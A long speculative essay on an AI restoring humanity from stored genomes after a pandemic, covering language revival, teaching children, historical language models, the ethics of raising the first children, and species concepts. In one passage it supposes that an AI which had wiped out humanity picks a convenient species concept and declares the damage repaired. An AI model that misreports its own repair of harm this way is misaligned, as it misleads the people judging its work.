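Hebrew had no native speakers for about 1,700 years, and Wampanoag, an Algonquian language of Massachusetts, had none for more than a century. Both now have native speakers again, so a language can return to daily use after a very long break.

During the centuries when Hebrew had no native speakers, Jews continued to pray, study and write letters in it, and travellers from different countries sometimes spoke it to one another. When Eliezer Ben-Yehuda moved to Jerusalem in 1881 and decided to speak only Hebrew at home, he already knew the language well, and so did many of his neighbours. Historians usually call his son, born in 1882, the first native speaker of modern times. Schools that taught in Hebrew then spread it to thousands of children. In a census taken during the First World War, about 40% of the Jews in Palestine gave it as their main language.

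Reviving the Wampanoag language is closer to the restorer's problem. Jessie Little Doe Baird, a member of the Mashpee Wampanoag tribe, began the project in 1993 and later studied linguistics with Kenneth Hale at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They worked from a Bible printed in 1663 and from letters, wills and deeds that Wampanoag people had written. When these sources lacked a word or didn't show how to pronounce it, Baird and Hale could work out what was missing from related languages, some of which still had speakers. Baird's daughter, born in 2004, grew up speaking Wampanoag.

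The AI's one advantage over both projects would be that it could play recordings of native speakers instead of guessing at their accents. But the revivers could already talk, and they filled gaps in the old language with habits from the languages they had grown up with. Much of modern Hebrew's pronunciation and some of its sentence patterns came from Yiddish and other European languages. The revivers also had families and neighbours who wanted the language back and would use it with the children, whereas the AI's children would have only the AI and one another to talk to.

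Whoever raised the first generation would also have to choose which languages to teach. People speak about 7,000 languages today, and a hundred children could probably keep only two or three in daily use. The others would survive in records, from which later generations could revive them, much as Jessie Little Doe Baird revived Wampanoag from written documents.

### Recordings and teachers

Playing recordings to the children would probably not teach them to speak. The regent honeyeater, an Australian songbird with fewer than 250 left in the wild, shows the difference a live teacher can make. Zoos have bred the species since 1995, but they started with nestlings and kept the young males together, so the zoo birds never learned the wild song. *Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird* (Appleby, Langmore and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to teach it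 to them over three breeding seasons.

Young males that heard only recordings failed to learn the song, whether they lived in a group of nine or in groups of four or five. Thirteen males that shared one live teacher also failed, because there were too many pupils for him to teach. Groups of four or five pupils with one or two live teachers learned the song so well that a statistical test could not distinguish their songs from wild ones. Some of the first successful pupils taught others the following year. Only two males in the zoo population knew the song when the project began. By the end, 32 males sang it, or 42% of the total. Meanwhile, the song had effectively disappeared from the wild, where males now sing a version with half as many syllables. If those two zoo males had died before the project began, the recordings would probably not have been enough to preserve the full song.

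Human babies also seem to need a live teacher. In 2003 Patricia Kuhl and colleagues reported that American nine-month-olds learned to distinguish two Mandarin sounds after 12 sessions with a Mandarin speaker. Babies who got the same sessions on video or audio learned nothing measurable. But in 2014 Sarah Roseberry and colleagues found that toddlers could learn new verbs from someone on a live video call, though not from a recording of one. The speaker on the call could respond to them, which seems to matter more than being in the room.

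An AI can also respond to a child. It could learn to speak fluently from the library and then talk to each child all day, which would suit babies far better than films. The children in Kuhl's and Roseberry's experiments all went home to human families, so neither experiment shows what a child would learn with no human adults. But the honeyeater project suggests that the AI might have to succeed only with a small group of children, who could then help teach the next.

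### What models of the past get wrong

Before the AI could teach human culture, it would have to understand that culture from what people had left behind. Several groups have tried something similar by training language models only on texts from before a set date. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on English texts from 1700 to 1913. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a larger model on English texts from before 1931, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish texts from before 1918. Nobody alive today was an adult in 1913, so people building a model of that period have to rely on what was left behind, almost as the AI would.

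These models can converse in something like the language of the time, but their knowledge is patchy. When Luo and colleagues asked them about historical events, Talkie gave the right year and some correct detail for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff date, and the better version of TypewriterLM did so for 6.2%. Both models are small by current standards, and scanning errors make old books hard to learn from. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine-read scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on copies that humans had typed out. A record of today's culture would mostly avoid scanning errors, because people now write on computers.

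Large general-purpose models do better, even though they were also trained on later writing. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. For some questions, a model must write a passage that a particular kind of person might have written, such as an Indian historian in the 1920s. Real passages average 90 points on these tasks, while the conversational version of Talkie scored 32.9 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 71.7. Two years earlier, GPT-4o had scored 26, so the best models are improving quickly.

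Underwood and colleagues found that even the best models produce pastiche when they write characters from the past, exaggerating whatever looks most different from the present. Characters say "thee" and "thou" when real people would not have, and women are implausibly pious. An AI that made the same mistake about us might raise children in an exaggerated version of twenty-first-century culture. But it might also be able to recognize the mistake. When the researchers showed models their own poor answers beside authentic ones, the models that reason before answering picked the authentic one 71 to 84% of the time.

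The builders of historical models also struggle to keep modern influences out of them. Talkie contains information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began after its cutoff. TypewriterLM produced an answer about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, because its training data included journals that had started before 1913 and were still running decades later. Levine and colleagues used a modern AI, Claude, to help teach Talkie to hold a conversation, and after this training a smaller version talked in lists, like a chatbot. Starting from a modern model doesn't avoid the problem. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that a few hundred examples can teach a modern model a fairly good period style, but doubted that such training alone would remove the risk of anachronism. The AI in the running case would have to keep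 ten thousand years of its own habits from influencing the children it raised.

The models also reflect the gaps in their training text. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books in Harvard's collections, and less than 0.01% comes from a collection of dialogues. Underwood and colleagues note that published writing mostly reflects the experience of elites, so a model meant to represent people picked at random from the streets of 1850 would need a different test. Today's record is much broader, since it could include home videos, phone calls and text messages. But people rarely film what bores them, so a restorer might find many videos of birthday parties and hardly any of someone putting a child to bed.

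A language model could be a useful part of the record because a finder could ask it questions that no book answers directly. The LifeShip capsule on the Moon already contains the code for one. If a model filled a gap with a plausible guess, though, no human would be left to correct it.

### The first children

Every child in the first generation would grow up without human parents, and some might be born ill. Britt Wray, who has written a book about de-extinction, asks in *Is Talking About De-Extinction a Moral Hazard?* (Nautilus, 2017) who would teach the newborns "how to be the humans we're meant to be". She also reports a public debate in which the ethicist Gregory Kaebnick said that recreated humans would be "stuck in the zoo" and would almost certainly be frightened and lonely.

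The strength of the zoo comparison depends on who restores humanity and how it died out. Wray points out that after a nuclear war or a climate catastrophe, restored people might have to live in artificial habitats because the environment outside could not support them. The pandemic in the running case leaves the air, soil and rivers much as they were, so the children could eventually go where they liked if the virus had gone and the AI let them. Visitors who raised humans on another planet might have to keep them in an enclosure.

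Similar objections come up when people discuss recreating Neanderthals. In a 2010 article in *Archaeology* magazine, the philosopher Bernard Rollin worried that a Neanderthal might face mockery and fear and would have no peers, though he saw no great wrong in cloning itself. The Harvard geneticist George Church told the German magazine *Der Spiegel* in 2013 that anyone who tried it would have to create a group, so that the Neanderthals had some sense of identity.

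Creating a group would help restored humans too, and the AI needs hundreds of founders anyway. The children would also have the library, whereas nobody can tell a Neanderthal child what its people's songs were or what they called themselves. And there would be no human majority to mock them. But they would depend far more on their makers than a cloned Neanderthal would, because nobody else would exist to object if the AI treated them badly. A Neanderthal child in Boston would have courts, newspapers and neighbours who might take its side.

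Curiosity is a poor reason to make a child. Genie's researchers cared about her, and one of them took her into his home for four years. After the research funding ended, she left and passed through several foster homes, at least one of them abusive, and largely stopped speaking. A restorer that wanted humans mainly as specimens might lose interest in the same way, and its children would have no other family. It should have a plan to look after them for life, regardless of what it learned from them.

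A defender of restoration could reply that the children have no complaint as long as their lives are worth living, because otherwise they would never have existed. Derek Parfit, who made this puzzle famous, still held that it is worse to create people who will have bad lives if you could instead create the same number of other people with better ones. The AI nearly always has that option, because it can wait. Nobody suffers during the wait, so if another century of practice on other mammals would mean fewer sick babies or better caregivers, the AI has little excuse for starting sooner. The main exception is when the record is decaying faster than the AI's skill improves.

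The children would also grow up with duties they had not chosen. The AI would rely on them to bear and raise the next generation and to keep up the languages, the music and everything else in the library, but they might not want to. Ordinary children keep what they like of their parents' culture and drop much of the rest, and the AI's children should be free to do the same. The AI could preserve more of our culture by forcing them to live as we did, but it would then be running the zoo that Kaebnick described.

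## Whether the new people would belong to Homo sapiens

Biologists disagree about what determines whether the AI's children belong to *Homo sapiens*, though it isn't upbringing. A species concept is a rule for sorting organisms into species, and biologists have proposed more than twenty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species*. Some of these rules use descent, while others ignore it and use appearance, DNA, the ability to interbreed, or ecological role.

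All these rules place people alive today in one species. Any two of us look alike compared with a chimpanzee, our DNA is nearly the same, and men and women from opposite sides of the world can have children together. The rules could give different answers for restored people, who might match us in body and DNA without having been born to human parents.

No official definition of a species settles whether the new people would belong to Homo sapiens. Pušić, Gregorić and Franjević (2017), in *What do Biologists Make of the Species Problem?*, surveyed 193 biologists, and 80% of those who answered the question said that no single species concept fits every branch of biology. About 32% mostly used a concept based on interbreeding, 17% used one based on ancestry, and 12% used none. The researchers recruited people by asking heads of department to pass the survey on, so these percentages are rough.

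Suppose first that the AI gives the children complete human genomes, human mitochondria and the right chemical marks on their DNA.

### Likeness and genetic clusters

Under the simplest rule, organisms belong to the same species if they are alike enough overall, and the children would easily qualify. Palaeontologists already rely on likeness because they can't test whether fossil organisms could interbreed. A palaeontologist who dug up the graveyard of an AI-built town would readily classify the bones as *Homo sapiens*.

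It is less clear how similar the new people would have to be to earlier humans. Beth Shapiro has written that nobody will ever bring back an extinct species, because the result would never be completely identical to it in body, genes and behaviour. Piotrowska (2018), in *Meet the new mammoth, same as the old?*, points out that the members of a species aren't identical to one another either, so it is unclear what the new animal is supposed to match. Campbell, in *A case for resurrecting lost species*, also traces Shapiro's denial to a demand for perfect likeness. Even siblings would fail that standard, so a fairer test is whether the children fall within the range of variation that existed among humans before extinction.

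The philosopher Julien Delord similarly argues that a recreated species would not be the original one, just as a clone of Hitler would not be Hitler. Slater and Clatterbuck, in *A Pragmatic Approach to the Possibility of De-Extinction*, reply that the clone would presumably still be human. Restoring a species requires new members of it, who don't have to be the same individuals as the old ones.

Many philosophers think likeness is the wrong test of species membership. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares a species to a family: your son's best friend isn't your child, even if he looks just like your son. The Week's *If it looks like a dire wolf is it a dire wolf* (2025) describes a surprising degree of consensus that an organism belongs to a species because of how it is related to others, not because of a particular set of genes. A likeness test can also be abused. Shapiro told Scientific American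 that for its dire wolves, Colossal was using a "morphological species concept", which goes by body form. Jerry Coyne objected in Why Evolution Is True's *Colossal Biosciences responds to criticism of the dire wolf de-extinction* (2025) that the company had rejected the interbreeding test in favour of this one.

A stricter test of likeness uses only DNA. In 1995 the biologist James Mallet proposed treating two groups as separate species if their genes form separate clusters, with few or no intermediates where the groups meet. A human set of chromosomes differs from a chimpanzee's about twelve times as much as it differs from another human's. Even if the AI made one mistake per million letters, it would add only a thousandth of the usual difference between two people. Each child would be genetically closer to the donor than the donor's siblings were, unless one was an identical twin. The children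 would therefore fall well inside the human cluster.

### Breeding with people who are dead

Under the interbreeding test, which the biologist Ernst Mayr made famous, organisms belong to the same species if they can breed together and have fertile offspring. The AI's children could pass this test with one another, which would make them a single species. It wouldn't show that they belong to ours, because no earlier human would be alive to breed with them.

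The philosophers Helena Siipi and Leonard Finkelman apply the test strictly, counting organisms as members of the same species only if they can actually interbreed. No restored animal could then belong to its old species. Slater and Clatterbuck think this is too strict, because it would also put two women, or two people who lived many generations apart, in different species.

The obvious alternative test is whether the children could have bred with earlier humans if they had met. Siipi and Finkelman object that we can only judge this by looking for similarities, so we are back to testing for likeness. They are partly right, but far fewer similarities matter for interbreeding. A rearranged chromosome might affect whether two people can have children, but red hair does not.

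The AI could also gather evidence on whether the new people could have had children with the original humans. Suppose it builds a woman from Ana's genome and a man from Ben's, and they have healthy, fertile children. Her eggs evidently work with sperm carrying Ben's DNA, and the original Ben's sperm carried the same DNA. Only something outside the DNA sequence could have stopped her from having children with the original Ben.

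If frozen embryos had also survived, the AI could test interbreeding directly. Hardly anyone would deny that a person grown from an embryo made before the pandemic is human, so someone built from a digital genome would pass the test by having fertile children with that person. Frozen sperm would also work if the AI used it before radiation killed it.

### Doing what humans did

The ecological concept defines a species by its niche, roughly its way of life and its place among other species. Slater and Clatterbuck note that even for mammoths the answer depends on which part of the niche you care about. Someone who wants grassland back needs an animal that grazes and migrates like a mammoth, while someone interested in predators needs suitable prey. They also ask whether the dodo's niche would still exist if no other animal had filled it but everything around it had changed.

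The human niche is even harder to describe, since it has to cover Arctic seal hunters, rice farmers and accountants. If it means reshaping the land with tools, fire and crops, then the later towns would fill it, but the first children, living on whatever the AI fed them, would not. The AI might also have been mining, building and generating power for the whole ten thousand years, in which case the children would have to take back some of that work before they counted as human. That seems absurd, since astronauts who depend on deliveries from Earth are still human. The ecological concept is more useful for organisms such as some plants, where the ability to interbreed is a poor guide to species boundaries. Pušić and colleagues asked biologists which species concept they mostly used, and only five of the 155 who answered chose the ecological one.

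### Are species like gold?

On an older view, a species is a natural kind, like gold. Every atom with 79 protons is gold, wherever it came from. If all the gold in the universe disappeared and stars later made more, the new atoms would also be gold. Something similar happened with technetium. Nearly all of the Earth's original technetium had decayed long before 1937, when physicists identified some that an American particle accelerator had made, and the new atoms are considered technetium, not replicas of it.

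If *Homo sapiens* were a kind of this sort, some inner feature or "essence" would make an organism human, and the AI's children would presumably have it because they have human genomes. The kind would simply have had no members for ten thousand years. Delord objects that a kind that outlasts its members never went extinct, but Slater and Clatterbuck reply that a species without living members is extinct, whatever happens to the kind.

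A bigger problem is that nobody has found the human equivalent of having 79 protons. Such an essence would have to occur in every human who ever lived and in nothing else, ever. Having 46 chromosomes fails on both counts, because most people with Down syndrome have 47, and Reeves's muntjac, a small deer, also has 46. Newborn babies can't reason or speak. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains why the search tends to fail for any species. A single mutation can remove a trait from one member, related species inherit many of the same genes, and unrelated ones can evolve the same feature, as primates and pandas both evolved opposable thumbs. Species also change gradually, so there was no first human whose parents lacked the essence. (Histories of the idea often begin with Aristotle, but Evolving Thoughts' *“Species” in the Stanford Encyclopedia* (2007) disputes that he held it.)

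For these reasons, evolutionary biology has largely done without essences, although individual biologists disagree more than philosophers often suggest. In the survey by Pušić and colleagues, 49% chose a definition on which every member of a species must share at least one trait, while 45% chose one on which members have traits in common but no single trait is required. Some of the first group may have been thinking of the ability to interbreed, which is a very different kind of trait from the atomic number that defines a chemical element.

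The second definition resembles the philosopher Richard Boyd's property-cluster account. Boyd holds that members of a species tend to share many traits because mechanisms such as interbreeding, inherited ways of developing and a common environment keep them alike. An individual can lack some of these traits and still belong to the species, as a three-legged dog does.

The AI's children would have the human cluster of traits, but at first they would be alike because the AI copied from the same set of files. Once they had children of their own, interbreeding and ordinary inheritance would again keep the population alike. Slater and Clatterbuck leave open whether that would be the same mechanism as before. If the same kind of mechanism is enough, Boyd's account would count the new people as Homo sapiens by their second generation at the latest. The account becomes a test of descent if the mechanism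 has to be one unbroken process. Boyd himself puts likeness above ancestry when the two conflict, which favours including the children.

### Ape mitochondria and guessed marks

So far the AI has had everything it needed. If it had to use chimpanzee eggs, though, the children might carry chimpanzee mitochondria.

Brown bears on Alaska's Admiralty, Baranof and Chichagof islands got their mitochondria and about 1% of their nuclear DNA from polar bears, but biologists still call them brown bears. The bears got their mitochondria through mating, while the children would get theirs in a laboratory, but definitions of a species based on likeness, genetic clusters or interbreeding don't depend on how the mitochondria were acquired. Mitochondrial DNA is also only a tiny part of a person's DNA.

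The comparison makes the children's case look a little stronger than it is, because polar bears and brown bears are close enough to interbreed, while human nuclear genes and chimpanzee mitochondria have been diverging for about six million years. In 1998, Carlos Moraes's laboratory found that one step of energy production in its human cells with ape mitochondria had lost about 40% of its capacity. Children with such cells might be ill, and the women would pass the mitochondria on to every later generation. The biologist Geoffrey Hill has proposed defining species by how well their mitochondrial and nuclear genes work together, and by that definition the mismatch would count against classing the children as Homo sapiens. But people who inherit serious mitochondrial diseases are still considered fully human.

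The AI might also have to guess some of the chemical marks on the DNA. Wrong marks at an imprinted gene cause some cases of Angelman syndrome, which severely affects speech and movement, but people with the syndrome are plainly human. Slater and Clatterbuck make the same point about an Asian elephant raised in a zoo. It doesn't behave like a wild one, so it may be useless for studying wild behaviour, but it is still an Asian elephant.

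Bad guesses might make the first generation look unlike any earlier people. Most of those mistakes would probably not last, because the body erases the marks on imprinted genes and sets new ones when it makes eggs and sperm. The second generation could then look ordinary. A strict likeness test would imply that non-humans had given birth to humans, so it makes more sense to say that the test was wrong about the parents, whose DNA was human all along.

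### A genome the restorer has improved

Because a virus had killed everyone, the AI would have a good reason to edit the genomes before using them. If it changed a hundred letters to make the children immune, they would clearly still be human. Some people already have a natural mutation that protects them from most strains of HIV.

Having some foreign DNA doesn't exclude a person from *Homo sapiens* either. Most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. No particular percentage marks the limit, and the number of genetic changes probably matters less than their effects.

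An AI that gave more priority to protecting people from viruses might rewrite their genetic code. Cells read genes in three-letter words, many of which have the same meaning. In 2019 Jason Chin's laboratory in Cambridge made a bacterium that uses only 61 of the 64 words. The team later removed the machinery for reading the other three, so that viruses, which still use them, could not reproduce in the bacterium. Nobody has done this to a whole human genome, which would take hundreds of thousands of changes, but the AI would have time to make them.

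If the AI only swapped words in the genome for others with the same meaning, the new people would make the same proteins as us. They would look like us and probably behave like us too. But if the AI also gave the spare words new meanings, to keep viruses from adapting, a child of one rewritten parent and one ordinary parent would misread about half of its genes and almost certainly not survive. The rewritten people would then be a new species by the interbreeding test, and they would also form their own genetic cluster, but they would still be *Homo sapiens* by overall likeness.

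Neanderthals are the reverse case. Geneticists have published several Neanderthal genomes, and the AI could raise a population from those instead. Neanderthals had children with our ancestors, so a simple interbreeding test might count them as *Homo sapiens*, although their skulls were clearly different. But modern people have unusually little Neanderthal DNA on the X chromosome, which suggests that some male hybrids had trouble fathering children. Still, if interbreeding were all that mattered, the AI might end human extinction without using the vault.

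### Four ways to describe the result

Siipi and Finkelman set out four ways to understand de-extinction. They were writing about animals, but each can describe the AI's children as well:

| Reading | Are the children *Homo sapiens*? | Is the species extinct after they are born? | Concepts it can fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | No, they are copies | Yes | Some interbreeding and ecological concepts |
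| Re-creation | Yes | Yes | None that they discuss |
| Non-extinction | Yes | No, and it never was | Possibly likeness and descent |
| Literal resurrection | Yes | No, but it was before | Likeness |

Siipi and Finkelman use "re-creation" for the strange idea that the children would be real members of a species that is still extinct. In everyday English, to recreate humans is simply to make them again, and some philosophers use the word for making close copies that may belong to a different species. Siipi and Finkelman's sense might seem to fit the first child, who would be human even though it would be odd to say that humanity was back. The oddness comes from doubt about whether there will ever be more people, and that doubt fades once there are whole towns of them.

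The interbreeding test supports replication only if it requires actual interbreeding. If the test requires only that the children could have bred with earlier people, literal resurrection is also possible. The choice between non-extinction and literal resurrection depends on the meaning of "extinct", not on biology. If a species is extinct when it has no living members, children who belong to Homo sapiens would literally resurrect it.

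### Which purpose counts?

Slater and Clatterbuck defend a pragmatic pluralism, in which no single concept is the right one and the purpose of asking decides which to use and how strictly to apply it. They give the example of a passenger pigeon raised by another species. It might never learn to fly like its ancestors, so it would be a poor guide to how they flew, but it could still be a good guide to how big they grew. They think there is no single answer to whether it is a "real" passenger pigeon.

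Critics say that if many species concepts are right, any concept is acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the pluralists' reply that a concept must meet standards, such as being consistent and making assumptions that biologists can test. These standards rule out silly concepts but leave several serious ones. An AI that had wiped out humanity could still pick the one that suited it, such as likeness, raise some children and declare the damage repaired. Anyone judging a restoration should therefore decide what the concept is for before looking at the result.

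For a town doctor using the vault's medical books, likeness and DNA matter, because she needs to know whether her patients' bodies work like those of the people in the books. A population planner needs to know who can have children with whom. Species hardly matters for deciding how to treat the children, since a child in pain needs help whatever we call her. It may not matter for conservation either. In *Why wake the dead?*, Lean rejects three arguments that animals produced by de-extinction ought to belong to the lost species.

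Whether human extinction was undone is a separate question, because people have more than one reason for not wanting humans to die out. You might want the world to contain creatures like us, who tell jokes, grieve and fall in love. In that case the best guide is how much the new people resemble us, and people with rewritten genomes would do nearly as well as those with unedited ones, even though they are a new species by the interbreeding test. Or you might want one particular population, the one that began in Africa about 300,000 years ago, to continue, much as you might want your family to continue and not just be replaced by a similar one. The new people's resemblance to us can't settle whether they continue that population.

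Pluralism therefore gives more than one answer, but not many. Much of the case for it comes from organisms unlike us. For example, an interbreeding test would leave bacteria and other asexual organisms without species, a problem that doesn't arise for humans. Without the AI's improvements, the children would pass the tests of likeness and genetic clustering, and any version of the interbreeding test that counts Cleopatra as one of us. They would pass the ecological test once they ran their own towns. The serious remaining objection is that they may not descend from us in the right way, since no humans were alive for the ten thousand years between us and them.

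## Whether a species can end and begin again

Many biologists and philosophers think of a species as a single historical thing. On that view, the ten-thousand-year gap may mean that the AI's children are not human, however human they seem. TalkOrigins' *Evolution and Philosophy* concludes from this view that if all humans died next year, humans could never arise again, but it adds that philosophers and biologists still argue about the view itself. Brigandt's *Biological species* describes the idea that species are individuals as the dominant position, at least among biologists.

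### Species as individuals

The biologist Michael Ghiselin argued in *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem* (1974) that species are individuals, meaning particular things, such as Mars, rather than classes of things, such as planets. On this view, species names are proper names, and species have no defining properties. Organisms are parts of a species, as your cells are parts of you, rather than examples of it. Ghiselin compared species to firms. An accountant may do exactly the same work as an accountant at a rival firm, but she belongs only to the firm that employs her.

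The philosopher David Hull defended the same view in *A Matter of Individuality* (1978; reprinted in Sober's *Conceptual Issues in Evolutionary Biology*, 2006). He draws partly on how biologists name species. They choose one specimen, and the name belongs to whatever species that specimen was part of, even if the specimen turns out to be abnormal. For *Homo sapiens*, the botanist William Stearn proposed in 1959 that the specimen should be Carl Linnaeus, who named the species. If Hull is right, the AI's children belong to *Homo sapiens* only if they belong to the same lineage as Linnaeus, however closely they resemble him. Resemblance doesn't determine the identity of an organism either, since a caterpillar is the same organism as the butterfly it becomes, while identical twins are two organisms.

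The argument against resurrection goes like this:

1. Species are the things that evolve by natural selection.
2. Selection can change a species only if organisms pass on their traits to later generations.
3. They pass them on by reproducing, and nothing reproduces at a distance.
4. So a species is an unbroken chain of generations, and it ends when the chain ends.
5. An individual that has ended cannot exist again.
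6. In the running case, the human chain ended with the pandemic.

It follows that whatever the AI raises, it isn't *Homo sapiens*.

The first four steps are Hull's. *Consilience Historicity and the Species Problem* (2019) sums up the same reasoning, that the members of a species can't be scattered around the universe because selection needs connected generations. Ghiselin stated the fifth step in 1997, in a passage that Slater and Clatterbuck quote. He wrote that an extinct species, like a dead organism, never comes back into existence. For Hull, a species is a segment of the tree of life, and a segment that has stopped can't turn up again on another branch. He insisted that this isn't a prediction about what nature is likely to do.

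In 1983 Hull imagined that a species of wild turkey gave rise to birds genetically identical to dodos, and asked whether the original dodos and the new birds would be one species or two. On his reading of the biologists he was discussing, who require members of a species to be connected by descent, they would be two species.

Something a little like this happened on Aldabra, an atoll in the Indian Ocean. Flightless rails lived there until the sea covered it about 136,000 years ago. After it emerged, flying rails settled there again and their descendants also lost the ability to fly, as Julian Hume and David Martill reported in 2019. By Hull's reasoning, which seems right, a second flightless population had evolved and the first was still extinct, although news outlets ran headlines about a bird that had come back from extinction.

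But nothing in the turkeys or the rails was copied from the birds that had died out, whereas the AI in the running case builds its children from the genomes of particular people. The dodo example shows that likeness isn't enough for membership in a species, but it doesn't show that copying is also insufficient.

Hull came closer to the AI's case when he imagined a scientist who makes a creature from scratch, identical to a human being. If the scientist then destroyed the creature, Hull wrote, it was never part of our species. If it had children with people born in the usual way, its genes would enter the human gene pool and it would become one of us. By this rule, the AI's first children could never join *Homo sapiens*, however many healthy descendants they had, because nobody born in the usual way would be left for them to have children with.

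### Things that exist with gaps

Some individuals apparently can stop existing and start again, although Ghiselin's comparison with organisms makes this seem obviously impossible. Slater and Clatterbuck give a stock example in philosophy, a watch that a repairer takes apart and puts back together. The owner collects the same watch, although for a week there was only a tray of gears. To the reply that the watch existed all along in pieces, Slater and Clatterbuck answer that it was in that case scattered in space instead of time, which is just as awkward for the claim that an individual must be all in one place.

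The watch is a weak analogy for the AI's children because its gears survive, whereas no part of any human survives if the vault contains only digital genomes. An adjourned chess game is a closer analogy. Tournament players used to stop long games for the night. Someone wrote down the position and cleared the board. The next day the players set up the position again, perhaps with different pieces, and everyone regarded it as the same game.

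Two chess players can resume an adjourned game the next day from a written record, but they are also the same players, and they come back intending to finish it. If both died overnight and strangers played on from the score sheet ten thousand years later, it would be much less clear whether the strangers were finishing the old game or starting a new one from an old position.

Some philosophers hold that any collection of things, however scattered, makes up a further object. On this view, everyone who lived before the pandemic and all of the AI's children together make up one object. But so do Cleopatra, Mars and a shoe, so making up an object isn't enough to make a collection a species.

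A species may also survive a break in its existence more easily than an organism can. Slater and Clatterbuck point out that a species' parts depend on one another much less than an organism's. A heart on its own dies within hours, but a few hundred people on an island can carry on without the rest of humanity. So even if Ghiselin is right that no organism returns from the dead, he would need a separate argument that no species does.

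### What is normal and what is necessary

In *On the Metaphysics of Species* (2004), Judith Crane argued that even if a species is something capable of evolving by natural selection, and selection requires an unbroken chain of generations, it doesn't follow that every species always has such a chain. Cars are capable of running on petrol, she observed, but that doesn't mean every car has petrol in it.

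Slater and Clatterbuck make a similar objection to Hull's claim that nothing reproduces at a distance. The claim is true of how organisms normally reproduce, but that doesn't exclude an unusual case such as a restoration. If Hull means that organisms could never reproduce at a distance, he is assuming what he has to prove.

These objections show that Hull hasn't proved his conclusion, but they don't show that a species can have a gap in its existence. A car with an empty tank still exists, whereas all that is left of the human species during the ten thousand years is a set of files. A defender of restoration has to explain how those files could connect the people before the gap with the people after it.

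Crane also doubted that the dodo example reveals a fixed rule. Biologists generally want the members of a group to share an ancestor that belonged to the group, and dodos descended from turkeys would not share such an ancestor with the original dodos. She suggested that biologists may insist on this only because the same genotype never evolves twice. If genotypes recurred fairly often, they might want to say that the dodo had evolved several times.

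The philosopher Philip Kitcher had already described a less fanciful case. Naturalists believed that one kind of whiptail lizard had arisen when two other species interbred. Kitcher supposed that it died out and that the same two species later interbred again, producing lizards indistinguishable from the first. He saw no biological purpose in calling them a new species. A critic can reply that the second lizards share ancestors with the first but don't descend from them. Slater and Clatterbuck note that a revived mammoth would have a better claim to belong to the original species, because it would have a causal link to the mammoths that died. The AI's children would also have a causal link to the humans who died.

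Biologists have never needed a rule for deliberately restored species. If an AI began restoring species regularly, biologists would probably revise their existing rules, so those rules are weak evidence about whether a species can end and begin again.

### Help with reproduction

In vitro fertilization has produced more than ten million people since 1978, and nobody doubts that they are human. Slater and Clatterbuck make the same point about gorillas conceived this way. They add that some species can't reproduce without help. A parasitic worm called *Spinochordodes tellinii* grows inside a grasshopper, then makes it jump into water, where the worm lays its eggs. The worm's line of descent is unbroken even though it depends on the grasshopper.

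So neither outside help nor a delay breaks the chain of generations. Thaddeus Pierce was frozen as an embryo for about thirty years, and he is fully human.

IVF is a weaker guide to the case of a digital genome. In IVF, a sperm enters an egg, and both become part of the embryo. An AI would read a list of letters from a file and build new DNA to match, so nothing that was ever inside a human body would end up in the child. Slater and Clatterbuck acknowledge that critics will see a difference between helping animals to reproduce and reconstructing their DNA, but they think the line between the two is already blurring. They say that genetically modified tomatoes are still tomatoes. But those tomatoes grow from the cells of earlier tomatoes, so they don't settle the case of a digital genome either.

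### Delord's paradox

Julien Delord argues that a species cannot be resurrected, whether we think of it as a product of evolution or as a process. If it is a product, meaning the organisms themselves, then the period without any organisms is only a gap between one organism and the next. The species never really went extinct, so nobody resurrected it. If it is a process of living and reproducing, that process stopped for good when the last organism died, and the new organisms belong to the life process of whichever species bore them.

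On the second reading, a mammoth that developed from an elephant's egg inside an elephant would belong to the elephants' stream of life. By the same reasoning, a child from a chimpanzee's egg would belong to the chimpanzees' stream, even if her nuclear genome were entirely human. If the AI had made the egg from raw chemicals, she would belong to no earlier stream.

Slater and Clatterbuck accept the first reading and see no paradox in it. They define an extinct species as one with no living members, so if new members appear later, the extinction was real but not final.

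The second reading isn't as damaging as Delord suggests either. It assumes that a process can't stop and resume, but the chess game did. We would still need a reason to treat the new lives as a continuation of the old process, and that again depends on what carries over from the old lives to the new ones.

### What has to cross the gap

Slater and Clatterbuck consider several links that might connect an extinct population with a later one. The loosest requires only that the new organisms would have been different if the old ones had been. This requirement is too weak, because a flower and the moth that pollinates it meet it by shaping each other's evolution, yet they are two species. Elephants that engineers had redesigned from scratch, with mammoths as their inspiration, would meet it too.

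A rule that requires a chain in which each step shares material with the one before, or copies from it, is more plausible than a rule that requires some physical material to survive from the old population to the new one. The stricter rule excludes too much, since an ordinary line of descent can continue for thousands of years without any one DNA molecule surviving that long.

Monika Piotrowska defends a version of this in *Can We Reproduce The Woolly Mammoth?* on the American Philosophical Association's blog. She counts something as reproduction if the offspring contains material from the parent, that material helps the offspring develop the ability to reproduce, and the material or its descendants pass to the next generation. She thinks ancient DNA can meet these conditions even after scientists have copied it with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR).

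In PCR, each new strand forms against an old one. A machine that builds DNA from a text file has no old strand to work from, so a child made that way would seem to fail the first condition. The dried blood in a lunar archive would then be more valuable than a perfect digital genome. Suppose the AI builds two girls with identical genomes from Ana's file, but copies one short gene for the second girl from Ana's dried blood. Strangely, only the second girl would descend from Ana under this condition, although no test of their DNA could tell them apart.

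Piotrowska accepts that an elephant with only a small fraction of mammoth DNA would meet her conditions, and she agrees that it seems absurd to call it a mammoth. She answers that a link of this kind is necessary for belonging to the species but may not be sufficient. The case of the two girls is a problem for the claim that the link is necessary.

The possible restorations can be ranked by how much crosses the gap, from the strongest link to the weakest:

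| Case | What crosses the gap |
|---|---|
| A thawed human embryo | A living human organism |
| Campion plants grown from 30,000-year-old tissue | Living cells |
| The nucleus of a frozen human cell, put into a new egg | Human chromosomes and their chemical marks |
| DNA synthesized from a file | The order of the letters |
| A genome that an AI has completed by guesswork | The order of most of the letters |
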